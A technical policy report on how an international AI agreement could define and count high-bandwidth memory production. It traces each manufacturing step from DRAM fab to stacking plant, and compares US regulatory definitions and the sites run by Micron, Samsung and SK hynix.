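# Where to count high-bandwidth memory in an AI production declaration: DRAM fabs or stacking plants

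## How a stack of high-bandwidth memory is made

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory chips and joining them with vertical wires. Nearly every advanced AI chip has several of these stacks beside its processor. The stacked chips are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Manufacturers start making them on silicon wafers in large factories called fabs. They then process the wafers further, and stack and test the chips, often at other sites and sometimes in other countries.

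Under an AI agreement, governments or companies might have to declare how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they produce, and they would first have to settle what to count and where. DRAM fabs count their output in wafers, while stacking plants count theirs in finished stacks. The two figures are hard to compare because a saw cuts each wafer into hundreds of rectangular circuits called dies, some dies fail, and each stack uses about a dozen working dies. Anyone who writes or checks such a declaration therefore has to know the order of the manufacturing steps.

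### What the memory does for an AI chip

AI chips need HBM because they do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. For every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, the chip reads the model's weights and a growing cache of the conversation so far from memory, and the processor sits idle if the data arrive too slowly (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). Memory speed is the limit in most such work. HBM is faster mainly because it has more data connections. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, has 2,048 of them and carries at least 2,048 gigabytes per second, compared with 2.4 to 3.2 gigabytes per second for a single chip of DDR5, the standard memory of servers and PCs (Hsu, 2025, *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*). A circuit board cannot hold that many wires, so chipmakers mount the memory and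 the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with very fine wiring. The resulting package, with one or more processor dies and the HBM stacks next to them, is called an accelerator. All the leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM, according to Patel and colleagues. At Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, in August 2026, Micron said that accelerators' arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years, while HBM bandwidth grows less than twofold (ServeTheHome, 2026, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*).

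### The dies in a stack

Most of the dies in a stack are core dies, the DRAM dies that hold the data. Beneath them is a single base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Samsung calls these C-dies and the B-die, and puts four, eight, twelve or sixteen C-dies on each B-die, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Engineers name a stack by its core dies alone, so a "12-high" stack contains thirteen dies. Patel and colleagues count all thirteen as layers, so their layer count is one higher than the number of DRAM dies. TechInsights' teardown *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack with twelve 24-gigabit DRAM dies, 36 gigabytes in all, on top of a logic die.

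Base dies come from different wafers than the DRAM dies. SemiAnalysis reports that, for HBM4, Samsung makes base dies on its own 4-nanometre logic process, SK hynix uses a process of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, and Micron uses in-house technology. A count of DRAM wafers should therefore exclude base dies. This is easy when another company's foundry makes them, but harder at Micron, whose HBM4 base dies Hsu traces to its own fab in Hiroshima, because a memory fab's raw wafer total could include both kinds.

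### Inside the DRAM fab

A core die begins as part of a blank silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The industry counts one wafer start when the disc enters production. The fab first builds transistors and memory cells on the disc, as it would for any other DRAM. According to *HBM*, an article from Applied Materials, a large maker of chip equipment, a conventional DRAM takes around 700 process steps, and HBM adds only about 19.

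The next step, making through-silicon vias (TSVs), sets HBM apart. A TSV is a metal-filled hole that carries power or signals through a die to the next layer. SK hynix describes the procedure in its guide to packaging. The fab covers the wafer with a hard mask that leaves openings where the vias will go, then etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon. It lines each hole with an insulating oxide, which keeps the copper from contaminating the silicon, and adds a thin layer of barrier metal. It then fills the rest of the hole with copper by electroplating and polishes the surplus off the surface. Applied Materials puts the holes at about 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. At this stage they stop partway through the silicon, so engineers call them blind.

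The fab then lays down the metal wiring that links the transistors to one another and to the vias. This order is called "via-middle" because the vias are made after the transistors and before the wiring. A manufacturer could in theory make the vias before the transistors, or after the wiring is complete (via-last). Hsu, an analyst at the market research firm TrendForce, states that all HBM suppliers use via-middle. SK hynix presented the same sequence at Hot Chips 2026, with etching and copper fill before the wiring, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

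### Why there is no separate "TSV stage"

Through-silicon vias (TSVs) are etched and filled partway through making a DRAM wafer, before it has any wiring, and the wafer must then return to the fab's wiring tools. A company could carry half-built wafers to another building and back, but it makes more sense to put the etching and plating tools in the DRAM fab itself. A declaration form with one box for the fab and another for a TSV plant would therefore be wrong to treat them as two successive stages.

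The other half of the TSV work, grinding the wafer down from the back until the copper shows, can be done much later and somewhere else. Amkor (2018), a packaging contractor, says it receives 300-millimetre wafers with blind TSVs already in them, thins them, exposes the vias and finishes the back, but does not form TSVs itself. Its document covers wafers for side-by-side chip packages in general, so it shows that the work can be split this way but not how often HBM makers do so. Hsu divides the work similarly for HBM, with etching, copper fill and wiring in the front end and carrier bonding and grinding in the back end.

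Sources also differ slightly on where to draw the dividing line. Applied Materials sorts its 19 extra steps by the face of the wafer, ten on the front and nine on the back, and its front group includes the bumps as well as the vias. SK hynix assigns the front bumps to packaging. So "TSV line", meaning the tools that form and expose the vias, add bumps and thin the wafer, may refer to equipment in two buildings. Patel and colleagues note that the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity. Such a figure is ambiguous unless the declarer states whether it refers to forming the vias or exposing them, and a wafer that goes through the two steps at different sites could be counted in both sites' returns.

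### From finished wafer to loose die

Once the wiring is complete, the maker tests the wafer. The SK hynix flow that ServeTheHome recorded puts this test before the packaging steps for both core and base wafers, and lists no further test until the dies are stacked. This timing is useful to an inspector because the maker knows how many good dies each wafer carries before the wafer is thinned or cut.

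The plant next adds the front bumps, tiny copper pillars with solder caps that will later join one die to its neighbour. The wafer must then be ground much thinner, and thin wafers warp. Ordinary packaging lines tape the ground wafer to a frame, but SK hynix explains that this won't work here because the back of the wafer still needs its own bumps. The plant instead trims the wafer's edge to prevent cracks and glues the wafer face down to a carrier, a second wafer that keeps it flat. Carriers have the same shape as memory wafers but contain no memory, so an inspector who counts every disc on a packaging floor will count too many.

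Once the carrier is in place, the plant grinds down the back of the wafer, then etches it to expose the copper ends of the vias, which now run through the silicon. The final thickness is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) gives around 50 microns for the core dies of 16-high HBM4. That can hardly be right for all sixteen dies, because they would total 800 microns and the standard limits the full stack to 775. Hsu's estimate of 20 to 25 microns leaves room for the joints and the base die. On either figure, the plant removes more than nine-tenths of the wafer's original thickness of about 775 microns.

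The plant then forms bumps on the back of the thinned wafer, detaches the carrier, tapes the wafer to a frame and dices it into separate core dies. Until dicing, the number of wafers changes only through breakage.

### The top die

The top core die needs no TSVs because it has no layer above it to supply with power and signals. Patel and colleagues report that wafers for top dies have no TSVs and receive bumps only on the side that faces down into the stack. Makers also leave the top die much thicker than the rest so that it can withstand handling in later packaging steps.

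A 12-high stack therefore takes eleven core dies from TSV wafers and one from a wafer without TSVs. Anyone who estimates DRAM use from TSV wafers alone will miss one core die in twelve, or one in eight for an 8-high stack. The wafers without TSVs are easy to mistake for ordinary memory because they never go through the TSV tools.

### Bonding, sealing and final test

The base dies have not yet been cut from their wafer when stacking begins. SK hynix describes the base wafer staying on its own carrier while a machine picks up good core dies and places them on it layer by layer, building stacks of memory across the wafer.

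Manufacturers join the layers in one of two ways. Samsung and Micron have mainly used thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). A film lies between the dies, and the machine presses and heats each layer, to more than 300°C according to Hsu, before adding the next. SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It places all the dies, melts all the solder in one pass at a lower temperature, and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens. For 12-high stacks it has moved to a hybrid of the two, Advanced MR-MUF, in which the machine presses each layer gently and a single reflow then completes the solder joints.

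The choice of method doesn't change how many dies go in or how many stacks come out, but it does change how many machines a given output takes. A plant that uses film ties up a bonder for a full heating cycle at every layer, and Patel and colleagues judge the batch method far more productive. SK hynix makes the same claim for its process and adds that it sheds heat better. ServeTheHome's notes from the company's Hot Chips talk reverse both claims, which looks like a slip in live reporting. Either way, nobody can convert a number of bonders into a number of stacks without knowing the method. The presence of thermal-compression bonders doesn't identify the method, because SK hynix buys them too.

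After bonding, the plant seals the columns in resin, removes the carrier and grinds the whole assembly to its final height. It tests the stacks while they are still joined at the base and then cuts them apart. In the industry, a stack that passes is called a "known good stacked die". Before the final cut, a stocktaker will find a wafer of base dies with a sealed column of memory on each. If the plant enters this as a wafer, it will be counted with DRAM wafers, which hold something quite different. It is more sensible to enter the number of stacks on the wafer and mark them as unfinished.

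A separate packaging step, usually at another company, puts the finished stacks on an interposer beside the processor. This makes them part of the package, with no socket or removable module. Micron's example at Hot Chips was a graphics processor with eight HBM4 stacks. SK hynix told the same conference that packagers used to attach memory last and now attach it first, so the stacks have to survive the rest of the assembly. Presumably some stacks that passed their final test will be lost there, so the number shipped will slightly exceed the number in working accelerators.

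### Where hybrid bonding stands

Hybrid bonding could change this sequence. In this process, manufacturers polish two surfaces flat and join copper directly to copper, with no bumps between them. The plant places the dies at room temperature and then heats them to more than 200°C to form the bond. Without bumps the layers sit closer together, which matters because stack height is limited. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, caps an HBM4 stack at 775 microns, up from 720 for the previous generation. A standard logic wafer is also 775 microns thick, so a taller stack would stick out above the processor beside it.

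Memory makers have planned for years to adopt hybrid bonding, but HBM4 went into mass production with bumps. Samsung had publicly committed in May 2025 to using hybrid bonding for HBM4, and in March 2026 it still presented the technique as the route to future stacks of sixteen layers or more (Notebookcheck, 2026). In July, *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026) cited industry sources who thought that Samsung and SK hynix might take longer than expected to adopt it. At Hot Chips on 23 August, Jaesik Lee of SK hynix said that he did not expect the technique to be ready for HBM4E, the next generation, which by Tom's Hardware's estimate means HBM5 at the earliest. At the time, SK hynix had 12-high HBM4 in mass production and 16-high HBM4 in customer qualification, both without hybrid bonding.

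Days later, Chiang (2026) reported in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* that cost and process-control problems could delay hybrid bonding beyond HBM5 as well. The industry is also discussing a higher height limit of 825 to 900 microns for 20-high stacks, which would again remove the need for hybrid bonding. However, Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) still places its first use in HBM4E and HBM5, towards the end of the decade. Lee spoke for only one company, and Samsung could adopt it first. A declaration drafted now can assume bumps for current production, though it would be prudent to ask for the bonding method.

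The effect of this change on counting depends on which version HBM makers adopt. In die-to-wafer bonding, the plant still places tested dies one by one on a wafer, so the bump steps disappear but the countable objects stay the same. HBM makers are heading for this version because it lets them leave out dies that failed the wafer test. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the plant joins whole wafers, including their bad dies, and dices them afterwards, so there would be no loose core dies to count. Researchers at SAIMEMORY have built a memory this way, with eight DRAM layers on one logic layer, for a paper at the VLSI Symposium (2026). Samsung's long-range plan, zHBM, which is not close to becoming a product, would bond DRAM wafers directly to the processor, with no interposer. A finished HBM stack would then never exist as a separate item, and a rule that counted only stacks would have nothing to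 count.

### The steps and what leaves them

For a stack with bumps, which is to say all current HBM, the sequence runs as follows.

| Step | What happens | Object that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory cells | The DRAM fab builds transistors and cells on a blank wafer | Wafer |
| 2. TSV formation | The fab etches holes and fills them with copper; top-die wafers skip this | Wafer with blind TSVs |
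| 3. Metal wiring | The fab connects the circuits | Wafer with complete circuits |
| 4. Wafer test | The maker records which dies work | Wafer with a known number of good dies |
| 5. Front bumps | Plating adds copper and solder to the front | Bumped wafer |
| 6. Carrier mounting | The plant glues the wafer face down to a carrier | Wafer on a carrier |
| 7. Thinning and TSV exposure | Grinding and etching bring the copper out at the back | Thinned wafer on a carrier |
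| 8. Back bumps | Plating adds bumps to the back, and the carrier comes off; top-die wafers get no back bumps | Thinned wafer |
| 9. Dicing | A saw separates the core dies | Die |
| 10. Bonding | A machine stacks core dies on the uncut base wafer | Base wafer with unsealed stacks |
| 11. Sealing | Resin encloses the stacks, and grinding sets their height | Base wafer with sealed stacks |
| 12. Final test and cutting | The plant tests the stacks and cuts them apart | Stack |
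| 13. Mounting | A packaging plant joins stacks and processor on an interposer | Accelerator |

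## Deciding what the declaration is for and which memory it covers

A drafter could ask for a count after any of these thirteen steps, and the best choice depends on what the agreement's members want to use the count for. They might want to follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, cap how much a country produces in a year, or judge how fast a country could expand production if it left the agreement. A count that serves one of these purposes can be almost useless for another, so it makes sense to settle the purpose before the units.

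### What each purpose needs to know

Inspectors need objects that keep their identity to follow AI chips, and finished stacks are the earliest memory products that do. While a DRAM wafer is in the fab, nobody knows which of its dies will work or which accelerators they will end up in. A finished stack goes into a single accelerator and normally stays there. The declaration would therefore list how many stacks of each type each stacking plant shipped to each packaging plant. The packaging plant would report how many it mounted, scrapped or sent back.

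US export law already contains a small system of this kind. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted HBM exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It made an exception for companies from the United States and allied countries that send the less sensitive kinds of HBM there for packaging. Unless the packaging plant also belongs to a US or allied company, it must return the finished packages to the exporter, who checks that they contain as many HBM units as went out. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must either explain the gap before shipping more to that plant or that customer, or report it to the agency within 60 days. Even within that margin, 1,000 out of 100,000 stacks could go missing without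 explanation, enough for 125 accelerators with eight stacks each.

The number of stacks is a poor unit for a yearly cap because a company could obey the cap and still produce more memory by building taller stacks. Twelve 24-gigabit dies hold 36 gigabytes and sixteen hold 48, so switching from 12-high to 16-high stacks would allow a third more memory under the same cap. A cap in gigabytes prevents this, though it treats fast new memory and slow old memory as equal per gigabyte. The drafter also has to define when a stack counts as produced. Otherwise a plant close to its limit in December could leave sealed stacks untested on their base wafers until January to count them toward the next year's cap.

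Output figures are least helpful for judging how fast a country could expand. An inspector would need to know about idle tools and DRAM lines that now make phone and server memory. The inspector would also need to know about stocks of wafers, loose dies and stacks, including any bought early, as Chinese companies did before the 2024 US rule. Most of this information is at the DRAM fabs and TSV lines, where the natural unit is wafers per month.

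A plant's capacity and output can differ widely. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing the conditions for American chip subsidies, companies and others commented that most plants do not always run at their full designed capacity and that production varies from quarter to quarter with demand (*Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*, 2023). They also asked how to treat plants still waiting for equipment. NIST decided to write a baseline capacity for existing plants into each recipient's funding agreement. An AI agreement could do the same for each DRAM fab, and the declaration would then list the baseline, the tools added since, and actual output separately.

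### What one draft agreement leaves open

All three purposes appear in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The paper presenting it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.

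Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip production so that every new AI chip is tracked from production until someone installs it in a declared facility. Monitoring "will start with fabrication", and the monitored activities include fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place, production of AI chips must stop until the technical body accepts the monitoring arrangements. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, may also limit annual production of AI chips. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build up stocks or spare capacity for a rapid "breakout", a dash to build superintelligence before others can stop it.

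In bracketed notes, Scher and colleagues leave the details to an annex they have not written. It would have to define AI chips, production facilities and "relevant hardware", settle the list of activities and describe the monitoring methods. Until then, "fabrication" of HBM has two reasonable meanings. Engineers usually mean the wafer work in a DRAM fab, in which case stacking belongs under packaging or assembly. But one could also argue that no HBM exists until there is a stack, so fabrication happens at the stacking plant and the DRAM fab only supplies material.

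The choice matters most for the rule on halting production. Suppose inspectors cannot monitor a large DRAM fab. If the annex includes DRAM fabs, this one would have to stop making wafers for HBM but could go on making phone memory, and someone would need a way to tell which it was making. If the annex includes only stacking plants, the fab could keep making HBM wafers and stockpile them outside the system.

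Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have small side effects because AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips made by the same processes. That is reasonable for a finished accelerator but much less convincing for a DRAM wafer, which looks the same whether it is meant for HBM or ordinary memory until the TSV tools reach it. They recommend starting with HBM production, logic dies and the later steps, and note that two or three companies dominate the HBM market. Few companies would therefore need to make a declaration, though what they should declare is still vague.

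The proposed yearly limit is also on AI chips, which the draft defines as circuits designed primarily for AI computations. A memory stack hardly fits that definition, so under this draft an HBM total would serve mainly as a check on the chip total. For example, a country with eight million stacks, counting imports and inventory, cannot have made more than one million accelerators that use eight each.

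Gigabytes would be useful for this check because the draft already uses them elsewhere. It requires monitoring for any chip cluster with more computing power or more accelerator memory than sixteen Nvidia H100s, and it sets the memory threshold at 1,280 gigabytes. Thirty-six of the 36-gigabyte stacks described earlier would exceed it. Parties must also update a register of the type and quantity of chips in such clusters at least every 90 days. If HBM declarations used gigabytes and the same interval, an analyst could calculate the memory in the registered chips and compare it with what the stacking plants had shipped.

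### Defining a stack

The draft's annex would need a definition of HBM, and US export law offers one to borrow. In its December 2024 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security set a threshold for what it calls memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

Memory counts as HBM if the result is greater than 2. The area is that of the stack, or of the package if the stack sits inside one. At the time, every HBM stack in production exceeded the threshold.

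HBM4 and DDR5 both fall well clear of the threshold, on opposite sides. An HBM4 stack carries at least 2,048 gigabytes per second, so it would have to cover 1,024 square millimetres, a square 32 millimetres on a side, to fall to the threshold, and real stacks are far smaller. A DDR5 chip that carries 3.2 gigabytes per second would have to be smaller than 1.6 square millimetres to qualify, which is not feasible.

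The agency chose bandwidth per unit of area rather than bandwidth alone so that a chipmaker could not escape the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The definition also covers memory that does not follow JEDEC's standards, which matters for a treaty because a country that builds its own supply chain might develop its own format.

HBM mounted with a processor falls outside the definition if the main function of the combined package is processing. The package may then fall under the rules for AI processors, depending on its computing performance. A base die does not exclude a stack from the definition, because the rule expressly includes HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as a control interface and contains the circuits for sending and receiving signals.

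This boundary works well for export control, where an official has to classify one shipment at a time. In a production declaration, it removes stacks from the HBM count when a packaging plant mounts them, so the form needs a line for stacks mounted during the period. Without that line, the same stacks could appear in both the memory and the accelerator returns, or in neither if the processor beside them is too weak to count as an AI chip. If someone later recovered HBM from such a package, it would return to use without any record.

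### Defining DRAM wafers and dies

The legal test for bandwidth density applies to a stack or a package, so it can't be used on wafers of core dies at the DRAM fab. A treaty that copied only this definition would not cover HBM dies until the stacking plant bonded them.

A separate US definition, of "advanced-node" DRAM, applies to an earlier stage of production. The agency uses it mainly to decide which factories should face limits on buying equipment and receiving help. Until December 2024, the definition set a limit of 18 nanometres on half-pitch, which is half the spacing between repeated lines in the memory array. But a fab could pack in more memory without reducing the half-pitch, by redesigning the cells or stacking the dies. The December rule replaced the half-pitch test with either a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

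These figures lasted about six weeks. They came from an industry roadmap's theoretical model of 18-nanometre DRAM, and the agency found that the products of real fabs did not match it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), widened both tests and added a third. DRAM is now advanced if it meets any one of the following:

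- a memory cell area of less than 0.0026 square micrometres
- a memory density greater than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 TSVs per die

The January rule also corrected an error in the December text, which gave the density limit in gigabits but told readers to measure capacity in gigabytes, a unit eight times larger. For example, Choe (2025), an analyst at TechInsights, lists a 16-gigabit die of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory used in phones, with an area of 36.68 square millimetres. Its density is about 0.44 gigabits per square millimetre, well above the December limit. Anyone who followed the December text literally would have got 0.055 and put the die outside the definition. A drafter who borrows these tests should copy the figures from the version in force, which the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes in its *Definitions of Terms*, and should work through an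 example like this before signing.

The tests apply to different objects:

| Test | DRAM wafer | Loose core die | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell area | Yes, once the fab has built the cells | Yes | Yes, by checking the dies inside |
| Memory density | Yes, die by die | Yes: capacity divided by die area | Yes: total capacity divided by footprint |
| TSVs per die | Yes, after TSV formation, but top-die wafers have none | Yes, except for top dies | Yes, by checking the dies inside |
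| Bandwidth density | No | No | Yes |

The density test can give different results for the same silicon at different stages of production, because stacking dies adds capacity but hardly increases the footprint. A die with 0.12 gigabits per square millimetre fails the test, while two such dies stacked together reach about 0.24 and pass. An older DRAM fab might therefore truthfully declare no advanced memory while the stacking plant it supplies declares a large amount, unless the wafers already qualify because of the number of TSVs.

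A more serious problem is that the cell area and density tests cover too much memory. Choe's phone memory has more than double the density required. If a treaty defined HBM wafers as "advanced DRAM", its totals would include a large share of the world's phone and computer memory, which would make changes in HBM production hard to see. The broad definition is still useful for judging how fast a country could expand HBM production, since the lines making other advanced DRAM are the ones that might switch to HBM.

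Only the TSV test comes close to counting HBM wafers accurately. It needs a minimum number of TSVs per die, because some server memory modules also use them, and it needs to include top dies, which may have no TSVs. A workable wording would cover DRAM wafers with more than 3,000 TSVs per die and any wafers without TSVs that the maker has assigned to the top layer of HBM stacks. To check the second group, inspectors would need access to the maker's production orders.

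### Units for capacity

The American subsidy rule also sets units of capacity. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law behind the subsidies, limits recipients' expansion of chip production in China and other countries of concern, so NIST had to define how to measure a plant's capacity. Section 231.117 of the resulting regulation uses wafer starts per year for a fab, stacked wafers per year where a fab makes wafers for wafer-to-wafer bonding, and packages per year for a packaging plant.

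Wafer starts are a suitable unit for a DRAM fab, as long as readers remember that the industry normally quotes them per month. Stacked wafers, the unit for wafer-to-wafer bonding, are harder to interpret because each contains several DRAM wafers. In the SAIMEMORY design described earlier, eight DRAM wafers and one logic wafer are bonded into one. A fab that starts 80,000 DRAM wafers a year for such a product would have an annual capacity of 80,000 DRAM wafers or 10,000 stacked wafers. If a maker changed its bonding method, its declared capacity could therefore appear to fall by seven-eighths with no change in the amount of memory. A declaration should include the number of DRAM layers next to any figure in stacked wafers.

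If plants declare packages per year, it is unclear whether an HBM stack counts as a package. The stacking plant seals and tests it like one, but another plant then puts it inside a larger package. If both plants report packages, one accelerator with eight stacks adds nine to the total. It is safer to use "stacks" and "accelerators". None of the three units fits a site that only thins wafers and exposes TSVs, because such a site neither starts wafers nor finishes packages.

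The subsidy rule's definition of *Legacy semiconductor* in the Code of Federal Regulations still classifies DRAM by the 18-nanometre half-pitch that the export rules abandoned. A drafter who takes capacity units from one rule and product definitions from the other should check that both cover the same fabs.

### Memory at the edge of the definition

Some AI chips don't use HBM. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an accelerator with GDDR7, a memory developed for graphics cards, and Qualcomm announced accelerators with LPDDR. Neither type of memory meets the bandwidth test. A GDDR7 chip with 32 data lines, each running at 32 gigabits per second, carries 128 gigabytes per second. To qualify as HBM, it would need a package smaller than 64 square millimetres, but the usual package is more than twice that size. The LPDDR5X die that Choe lists would have to carry more than 73 gigabytes per second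 to qualify, but a die of this type with the usual 16 data lines carries less than a third of that.

Leaving these memories out is probably right for a declaration of HBM production. They go into enormous numbers of phones, laptops and games machines, so inspectors would learn little about AI from a form that covered all of them. But an HBM total limits only the number of HBM-based AI chips a country can make. The draft treaty would still cover accelerators that use other memory as AI chips, but inspectors would have to find them by counting processors. Scher and colleagues suggest large HBM capacity as one sign of an AI chip, and these accelerators lack it. If they became common, the agreement could require memory makers to report large sales of GDDR and LPDDR to accelerator companies, without requiring a count of every wafer.

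DRAM bonded directly to a processor is harder to deal with because it may be as fast as HBM, or faster. The US definition classifies the combined chip by its "dominant function". The product counts as HBM if the logic layer only controls the memory, and as a processor if the logic layer is itself a processor, as in Samsung's zHBM plan. A base die that does some computing of its own falls between these cases, and two governments could disagree for years over which function is dominant.

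A definition based on the manufacturing method would avoid that argument. The US Treasury has one in its rules on American investment abroad. *Advanced packaging* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers assembling circuits side by side or on top of one another by methods such as TSVs and die or wafer bonding, whatever the finished product does. This is much too broad for a memory declaration because it includes products with no DRAM, but limiting it to products that contain DRAM makes it manageable. Any plant that bonds advanced DRAM to a logic die or wafer would then declare how many DRAM dies or wafers it used, even if no separate memory stack left the plant.

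## Listing the plants and the step each performs

Once the drafter has settled on a definition, someone has to list the plants it covers. The list is short because three companies make nearly all HBM. The research firm Counterpoint estimated their market shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron, according to *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수* (권, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. These shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding, so Chinese makers' share must be very small. An agreement that includes China would still have to list their plants.

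Identifying what each plant does is harder, because the industry calls almost any building with a cleanroom a "fab". SK hynix's "Indiana fab", for example, will make no DRAM wafers. The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK hynix to build HBM packaging fabs in Chungcheong region* (2026) described one of Samsung's plans as "an HBM fab and packaging facility", which could mean one plant or two, with or without DRAM production. A site list should therefore classify plants by the manufacturing step they perform, not by their names.

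The list also has to separate working plants from future ones. Physical events are the safest basis for this, because companies change their target dates too often. A site is operating once it processes wafers or stacks for sale, under construction once building has begun, and planned before that.

### Micron's chain across borders

According to Lim (2025) in *Singapore slots itself into the HBM supply chain*, Micron does its HBM design and process development in the United States, makes the memory wafers in Japan, and does the packaging and testing in Taiwan. The Japanese wafers come from Hiroshima. Micron confirmed in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it makes both the core dies and the base dies itself.

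Which country is credited with Micron's HBM therefore depends on where the agreement counts it. Counting wafers at the DRAM fab would credit all of it to Japan, and counting finished stacks would credit all of it to Taiwan. Neither method would currently credit any to the United States, although Micron is an American company. If the form asked only for "HBM production", Japan and Taiwan could each declare the same memory in good faith.

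"Taiwan" is also too vague for a site list. Micron's *Corporate profile* lists 13 manufacturing sites in 11 places, three of them in Taiwan (Taichung, Tainan and Taoyuan), but not the step each performs. Micron had been building another plant in Taoyuan, Fab 11E, for 2028. According to 권, Bloomberg reported on 5 November 2026 that work there had effectively stopped during a labour dispute. 권 adds that Micron's existing Taiwanese plants were running normally. An agreement that includes China would have to settle who files the return for plants in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

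A second stacking location, Micron's HBM packaging plant in Singapore, is close to opening. Micron moved the first tool into the plant on 19 November 2026 and expects first output in early 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) and DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026). When Micron broke ground in January 2025, it expected operations to begin in 2026. In December 2025, it was still telling investors that the plant would contribute meaningfully to its HBM supply in 2027.

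Micron already makes nearly all its NAND, the flash memory used for storage, in Singapore. A national total of Singaporean memory wafers would therefore be large, but it couldn't be used to estimate HBM output. The packaging plant needs an entry separate from the NAND fabs.

Micron expects its first new DRAM fab in Idaho to produce its first wafers in mid-2027 and a second to be operational by the end of 2028. In Hiroshima, the company has begun building a new cleanroom and will start moving in equipment in the second half of 2028 (Evertiq, *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility*, 2026). That expansion is aimed particularly at HBM (Hsiao, *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*, 2026).

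In its December 2025 remarks, Micron did not make clear whether Idaho wafers will go into HBM or, if so, where it will stack them. If they do, HBM wafers would come from two sources and could be stacked in two places, making four possible routes. An inspector in Hiroshima could then no longer assume that every HBM wafer shipped from there was going to Taiwan.

The same remarks mention an assembly and test plant in India, with no HBM role. "Assembly and test" could also describe a stacking plant, so it would be sensible for companies to list every memory site they own and write "no HBM" where that is true. Otherwise an inspector can't tell a site without HBM from one the company forgot to list.

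### Korean chains that stay in one country

Samsung is the clearest contrast to Micron. It makes its memory wafers at Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong and is building new lines to stack and test them at Onyang, all in South Korea (Sean 2026, *Samsung Onyang*). Samsung also makes its own HBM4 base dies, so a stack can go from blank wafers to final test without leaving the country. South Korea's government could collect the wafer and stack figures from the same company and compare them before filing. But the wafers never pass through customs between the DRAM fab and the stacking plant, so the government would have no border records to check against the company's.

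Samsung is reportedly preparing to give much of the cleanroom at P4, its fourth plant in Pyeongtaek, to HBM in 2027, at the expense of ordinary DRAM (DIGITIMES's *Samsung's P4 HBM push could worsen DRAM crunch in 2027*). The entry "makes DRAM wafers" would be true both before and after such a change, so the form also needs to record where the wafers go next.

Samsung broke ground at Onyang on 12 November 2026. It plans to spend 46 trillion won, about $34.5 billion, to turn an old chip-testing campus into five HBM lines, with nearly nine-tenths of the money going to equipment. Sean gives June 2028 for the first new line, about a year earlier than Samsung first planned, while Voltgrid News puts production at Samsung's new packaging plant in 2029. Both dates may be right, since a cleanroom can open long before the plant ships anything.

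Samsung's other packaging site is at Cheonan, near Onyang. The company would need to confirm which HBM steps it performs there, because "packaging" could cover anything from thinning wafers to testing finished stacks. Samsung should also explain how the Onyang plan relates to the 56 trillion won that, according to The Korea Times, it pledged to the region in July. If the Onyang money is part of that pledge, Samsung would still have to account for the other 10 trillion won.

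SK hynix also makes its HBM memory wafers in South Korea, but its chain is less self-contained because it relies on Taiwan's TSMC for its HBM4 base dies. According to SK hynix, its older fabs include M14 and M16 at Icheon and M15 at Cheongju. The company designed its newest fab, M15X at Cheongju, mainly for HBM and advanced DRAM. Hsiao reported that early production there was increasing (*SK Hynix M15X reportedly ramps early production*).

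Digital Today describes M15X as a front-end fab and P&T7, also at Cheongju, as a back-end fab. P&T7 is a packaging plant still under construction. *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion* (Wang, 2026) reports that SK hynix's board approved about 7.09 trillion won in July 2026 to speed it up. It is less clear what P&T7 will package, since Digital Today links the investment to demand for HBM and The Korea Times links it to demand for NAND. The plant might well handle both, and if so, its entry should give HBM separately.

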